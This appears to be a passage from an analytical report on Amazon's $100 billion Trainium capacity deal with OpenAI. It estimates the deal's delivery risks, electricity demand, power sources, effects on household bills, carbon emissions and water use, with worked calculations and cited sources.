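
The only public deadline is for the build-up to begin in 2027, which Amazon could claim to have met with a few racks running on 31 December. There is no public date for the first gigawatt or the second, so outsiders could not tell whether a slow build-up was late.

The private contract almost certainly has more detail. A customer spending $100 billion would normally insist on delivery dates, with credits or a right to cancel if the supplier missed them. Amazon has disclosed obligations related to chip performance, but these may cover only how well the chips work, not when they arrive.

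If OpenAI pays only for the capacity it receives, Amazon has a financial reason to avoid delays. At the earlier estimates of $6.25 billion to $9.1 billion per gigawatt-year, Amazon would miss $3.1 billion to $4.6 billion of revenue if it delivered one gigawatt six months late. It would recover that money only if the eight-year term were extended.

OpenAI might also want to slow down, for example if it ran short of cash, took longer than expected to adapt its models, or preferred its own Jalapeño chip. If other customers were waiting, Amazon could easily agree and rent the chips to them instead. Amazon would be more likely to hold OpenAI to the contract if demand fell. The companies could agree to a delay without announcing it, and investors might learn of it only from a later securities filing.

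## How much electricity it needs, and where that comes from

Two gigawatts running at full power all year would use 17.5 terawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 1.5 million US homes use. Amazon can probably supply it, because AWS added almost twice that much capacity in 2025. But the companies haven't said where OpenAI's Trainium capacity will be or which power plants will serve it. Efficient chips will let OpenAI do more with the electricity, but probably won't reduce the amount it uses. The effect on household bills is disputed, and depends mostly on who pays for new plants and power lines.

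### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

Gigawatts measure power, the rate at which electricity is used. Running constantly, 2 gigawatts of capacity would use about 17.5 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year (2 gigawatts × 8,760 hours). Real data centers use less because some servers are always idle or waiting for data. At an average load of 80%, the total would be about 14 terawatt-hours.

The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. At full load, OpenAI's Trainium capacity would use about 17.5 terawatt-hours a year, or 3.6% of that total. At 80% load, it would use 2.9%. Its share will be smaller by the time all the capacity is running. *Amazon to invest $1B into data center communities* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) cites a United Nations University projection that data centers will use 935 terawatt-hours in 2030, and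 OpenAI's capacity at full load would account for 1.9% of that.

The number of homes that would use as much electricity as 2 gigawatts of capacity depends on how much an average home uses. TelcoNews equates 2.2 gigawatts with about 1.6 million homes, which works out to 1.45 million for 2 gigawatts. Amazon assumes lower use per home, about 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, when it describes its clean energy projects. At that rate, the capacity would use as much electricity as 1.7 million homes at full load and 1.4 million at 80%.

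### Power usage effectiveness

These totals assume that the 2 gigawatts covers whole buildings. If it covers only the computing equipment, the buildings will need more. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the standard measure of this difference, is a building's total power divided by the power its computers use. AWS averaged 1.14 in 2025, according to Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary*, so for every 100 watts of computing it used another 14 for cooling, lighting and other overheads.

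| | Whole-building power | Energy at full load | Energy at 80% load | Share of 2025 world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GW covers whole buildings | 2.00 GW | 17.5 TWh | 14.0 TWh | 2.9% to 3.6% |
| 2 GW covers computing only | 2.28 GW | 20.0 TWh | 16.0 TWh | 3.3% to 4.1% |

Amazon compares its ratio of total data center power to computing power, 1.14, with averages of 1.25 for public clouds and 1.63 for companies' own data centers. Google's data centers are more efficient, with a ratio of 1.09 in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals it used more energy than New Zealand in 2025*. At Google's ratio, 2 gigawatts of computing would need about 0.1 gigawatts less total power than at Amazon's.

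PUE is an annual average, and cooling takes more power on hot days, so peak demand could be closer to 2.4 gigawatts. PUE also counts the electricity used by fans inside servers as computing power, which lowers the ratio for air-cooled machines like most of Amazon's Trainium3 servers.

### How fast AWS is adding power

Amazon added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity for AWS in 2025, including more than 1.2 gigawatts in the fourth quarter. OpenAI's 2 gigawatts would be about half of that total, or five months of additions at the fourth-quarter pace. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AWS was still on pace to double its 2025 capacity by the end of 2027.

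Amazon hasn't said what total it is doubling, but its water figures allow a rough estimate. AWS data centers withdrew 9.4 billion liters in 2025, or 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 78 terawatt-hours for the year, which is an average of 9 gigawatts of computing, or 10 gigawatts with overheads. The estimate could be inaccurate if the two figures cover different buildings.

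Capacity must exceed average use, so doubling it would mean adding more than 10 gigawatts in 2026 and 2027. OpenAI's full 2 gigawatts would be less than a fifth of that, and only part of it is due by the end of 2027. Anthropic's maximum of 5 gigawatts would require more of the same expansion.

### Where Amazon gets its electricity

Most large data centers draw their power from the grid through a local utility. To supply a gigawatt-scale campus, the utility often has to build new lines and power plants first. In November 2025 Amazon announced $15 billion of new campuses in Northern Indiana, with 2.4 gigawatts of capacity. The local utility, NIPSCO, plans to supply them with up to 3 gigawatts, TechInformed reports. Amazon will pay to use existing lines and for any new plants and lines. The planned supply is a quarter larger than the data centers' capacity, partly because plants need maintenance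 and sometimes fail. At the same ratio, OpenAI's 2 gigawatts would need about 2.5 gigawatts of supply.

Much of the new electricity supply in Indiana will come from gas. NIPSCO's plan for Amazon consists of about 2.6 gigawatts of gas turbines and 0.4 gigawatts of batteries. Gas plants suit data centers because they can run day and night, and a utility can build one much faster than a nuclear plant.

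Amazon also signs contracts to buy the output of wind and solar farms for years at a set price, which helps developers borrow money to build them. By January 2026 Amazon had backed 712 carbon-free projects with a total capacity of 42 gigawatts, which it expects to produce 131 terawatt-hours a year. That is 36% of what 42 gigawatts would produce running constantly, because sun and wind are intermittent. Amazon would therefore need about 5.6 gigawatts of similar projects to match 2 gigawatts of constant use.

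Nuclear plants are a better fit for data centers because they run almost constantly. Amazon has a contract with Talen Energy for 1,900 megawatts through 2042, nearly as much as OpenAI's 2-gigawatt commitment. The power comes from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where AWS has been building a data center next to the plant. Talen first planned to supply the data center directly from the plant. In November 2024, federal energy regulators rejected an expansion of that arrangement, which other utilities said would shift grid costs onto their customers. The larger contract delivers the power over the grid instead, and may not reach its full amount until 2032.

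Amazon has also invested in X-energy, which is developing small modular reactors. The companies aim to bring 5 gigawatts to the US grid by 2039, about five years after OpenAI's contract probably ends. Most of OpenAI's electricity will therefore have to come from plants that already exist or are quicker to build.

### A Trainium campus in Indiana

The best-documented Trainium site is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Anthropic uses it, and neither OpenAI nor Amazon has said that any of OpenAI's capacity will be there. But it is about the right size to show what 2 gigawatts involves. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates the dates and power in the timeline below from satellite images, permits and press reports.

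| Date | Buildings operating | Computing power | Months since land clearing began |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 MW | 16 |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 MW | 22 |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 MW | 25 |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 MW | 32 |
| March 2028 (projected) | 32 | 1,925 MW | 49 |

At a PUE of 1.14, the finished campus would draw about 2.2 gigawatts, the same figure TelcoNews gives. If Amazon had started an identical campus for OpenAI on the day they signed, that campus would have 400 megawatts in mid-2027 and 1.9 gigawatts in spring 2030, close to the early-2030 date suggested by Amazon's chip supply. Amazon can go faster, and probably will, by building at several sites at once or using buildings it had already started.

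Indiana Michigan Power, the campus's local utility, expects new data centers in its area to use twice as much electricity by 2030 as all its current customers combined. Global Energy Monitor's *Project Rainier power station* lists generating units there that Amazon owns and that serve only the data center. They are probably the backup generators visible in Epoch AI's satellite images, since the utility provides the main supply.

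*The New York Times* reported in June 2025 that Amazon had applied to pump up to 2.2 million gallons of groundwater an hour while it laid cables and foundations. State officials were investigating whether the pumping had dried up nearby wells.

### Whether efficient chips save electricity

Amazon claims that Trainium3 produces five times as many tokens per megawatt as Trainium2, and presents this as an environmental benefit. If the claim is true and 2 gigawatts of Trainium2 would do all the work OpenAI needs, Trainium3 could do the same work with 0.4 gigawatts, and annual electricity use would fall from 17.5 terawatt-hours to 3.5.

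OpenAI has committed to about 2 gigawatts regardless of how efficient the chips are. A fivefold gain in efficiency would give it five times as many tokens for the same 17.5 terawatt-hours a year. Moving from Trainium3 to Trainium4 would also produce more tokens from the same electricity. OpenAI would use less electricity only if it left chips idle, and it has little financial reason to do so. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, a year's electricity would cost about $1.05 billion, or 8% of the average $12.5 billion a year OpenAI would pay.

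OpenAI would have needed 10 gigawatts of Trainium2 to do the same amount of work as the 2 gigawatts it has committed to, but it probably would not have done all that work if it had needed so much power and money. OpenAI's finance chief is counting on this effect, known as the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads to greater total use.

Demand has grown fast enough to offset large gains in efficiency. Amazon said that Bedrock processed more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in all previous years combined. AWS's capacity is mostly sold out through 2027, so any power that one customer saves will go to another. Efficient chips could reduce total electricity use if demand grew more slowly than efficiency, but there is no sign of that yet.

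### Household bills

A new data center can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a utility has $1 billion of annual costs and sells 10 terawatt-hours, at an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 5 terawatt-hours. If the utility has spare capacity and its costs rise by $300 million, the average price falls to 8.7 cents. If it has to build new plants and its costs rise by $800 million, the average price rises to 12 cents. Regulators can prevent the increase by making the data center pay for everything built to serve it.

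Amazon says it pays the full cost of its electricity, and cites a study it commissioned from the consultancy E3. The study found that what Amazon data centers in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi would pay their utilities in 2025 and 2030 covered the cost of serving them in every case, and exceeded it in some. But four examples are a small sample, and this kind of comparison can miss how new demand affects the market price that everyone pays.

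An independent 2026 study by Asa Watten, John Bistline and Geoffrey Blanford also gives Amazon some support. According to Amuse on X, a newsletter sympathetic to data centers, the study found that data centers slightly reduced average US electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Developers tend to choose places where power is already cheap, which would make a simple comparison of states misleading, so the study used a 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fiber-optic cables often follow highways and attract data centers, but the 1947 planners weren't responding to today's electricity prices. The study's main limitation is that utilities had more spare capacity for most of that period than they do now.

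More recent evidence is less favorable. New Carlisle is in the area served by PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM held an auction to pay power plants to be available from mid-2025 to mid-2026, and its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost to existing and expected data centers. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that utilities in eight states committed $4.6 billion in 2024 and $3.1 billion in 2025 to grid upgrades that connect data centers, and that all customers would pay for the upgrades.

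In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, household electricity bills could rise by $14 to $37 a month by 2040, after inflation. This projection, cited in *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026), comes from the state legislature's audit commission. The commission also found that data centers were paying their fair share under current rates, but the projected increase would come from the cost of building for future demand.

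To protect other customers, Indiana's regulator approved terms for Indiana Michigan Power in February 2025 that require new data centers to sign for at least 12 years and pay for at least 80% of the power they reserve. If Amazon housed OpenAI's capacity under similar terms, its obligation to the utility would outlast OpenAI's eight-year contract. NIPSCO's president, Vince Parisi, says its agreement with Amazon will save existing customers about $1 billion over 15 years, according to Construction Review Online (2025). That would be about $12 a month each if shared equally among its roughly 480,000 electricity customers. The estimate comes from a company that benefits from the deal, and residents still worry about higher bills, according to the same article.

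The campaign group Food & Water Watch argues in *Bidding Against Bezos* that special electricity rates for data centers don't address the cause of rising prices, because data centers still compete with households for the same electricity. Supplying them separately would also be hard, because by the group's calculation a 1-gigawatt data center would need nearly 20,000 acres of solar panels to run constantly. At that rate, 2 gigawatts would need almost 40,000 acres.

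In October 2026, Amazon's Garman (2026) wrote in *The race our nation can’t afford to lose* that it was misleading to blame data centers for higher electricity rates. He pointed to the age of the grid, saying about 70% of power lines were over 25 years old. He also wrote that costs had risen in Illinois and New York but fallen in Indiana and Mississippi, although all four states have many data centers. State averages can't show whether data centers raise rates, because rates also depend on fuel prices, weather and regulation.

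Amazon has promised to pay its share of transmission costs, but KTVZ reported that the company did not explain how it would calculate that share. A new line usually serves many customers, so a small change in the formula can shift hundreds of millions of dollars from one group to another. One source quoted in OPB's *As electricity costs rise, everyone wants data centers to pick up their tab* (2026) called "fair share" a "pretty squishy term".

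Local opposition could also slow Amazon's expansion. Garman counted more than 100 proposed moratoriums on data centers across the United States. Amazon has promised to stop using nondisclosure agreements with government agencies and to spend more than $1 billion over five years in communities with its data centers. That spending averages about $200 million a year, or 0.1% of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. Amazon will also publish its energy and water use every year, according to *Amazon launches new data center commitments* (Capelouto, 2026).

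### Emissions

Emissions from OpenAI's capacity will depend on where it is. Amazon says its clean energy projects will produce 131 terawatt-hours a year and avoid 48 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 0.37 tons per megawatt-hour. An efficient gas plant emits about that much. If all the electricity for the 2 gigawatts came from such plants, emissions would be about 6.4 million tons a year at full load, or 5.1 million at 80%. Coal would roughly double or triple those emissions, and existing nuclear plants would emit almost nothing.

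Amazon's accounts will show much lower emissions. The company says that renewable sources matched 100% of its electricity use in 2025, but this means only that its projects produced as much electricity over the year as it consumed. Output from a solar farm in Spain can count toward the electricity used by a server in Indiana that runs on gas at night. TechRadar reports that Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity still rose 34% in 2025 and made up about a twentieth of its carbon footprint, which grew 16%. That suggests about 4 million tons of emissions for all of Amazon's purchased electricity, less than the 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity alone would emit if it ran on gas.

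The contracts still help if they lead developers to build clean plants that would not otherwise exist. Amazon announced about 8 gigawatts of new projects in 2025, but matching the electricity used by the 3.9 gigawatts of data center capacity it added that year would take 9 to 11 gigawatts of typical projects, depending on how heavily the data centers run. The Talen contract buys power from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, which was already running. Amazon's purchase may therefore leave other customers using more gas power, though Amazon argues that long contracts keep nuclear plants from closing.

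Supply chains accounted for 76% of Amazon's carbon footprint in 2025, and their emissions rose 20%. These include emissions from making the steel, concrete and chips in new data centers, as well as from much of Amazon's retail business.

Jassy defended Amazon's backup generators in an October interview with the venture capital firm a16z, which the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 translated in *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元* (2026). He said that Amazon must declare their emissions as if they ran constantly, but runs them for only about 0.1% of the year, or roughly 10 hours, for maintenance. If so, they add little to the total. Neighbors may care more about a long power cut, when hundreds of generators could run at once.

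### Water

AWS uses little water for its size because it mostly cools its buildings with outside air, and sprays water into that air only in hot weather. It averaged 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing in 2025, while TechRadar reports an industry average of 0.84 liters, seven times as much. At AWS's rate, OpenAI's 2 gigawatts would need 1.8 to 2.1 billion liters a year at full load. That is about as much water as 4,300 to 4,900 US households use, by Garman's comparison, although the electricity would supply about 1.5 million homes.

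Jassy made a similar point in the October interview, saying that golf courses use 200 times as much water as Amazon's data centers. The comparison shows that data centers are a small part of national water use, but a town has to supply a data center from its own wells or reservoirs.

Local water demand can at times be much higher than the annual average. Amazon says its usual cooling method needs water for less than 10% of the year. If OpenAI's capacity used its whole annual amount in a tenth of the year, it would need 13 to 15 million gallons a day in that period, which is the amount 43,000 to 49,000 households use. This would happen in the hottest weeks, when towns are most likely to be short of water. In 2025, 22% of the water for AWS's owned and leased data centers came from areas with high or extremely high water stress.

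Amazon's figures also exclude the water that power plants use to make the electricity. An efficient gas plant with cooling towers evaporates about three quarters of a liter per kilowatt-hour. Generating 17.5 terawatt-hours that way would take about 13 billion liters, six to seven times as much as the data centers would use directly. Wind and solar power need almost none, so Amazon's choice of electricity could affect total water use more than how it cools its chips.
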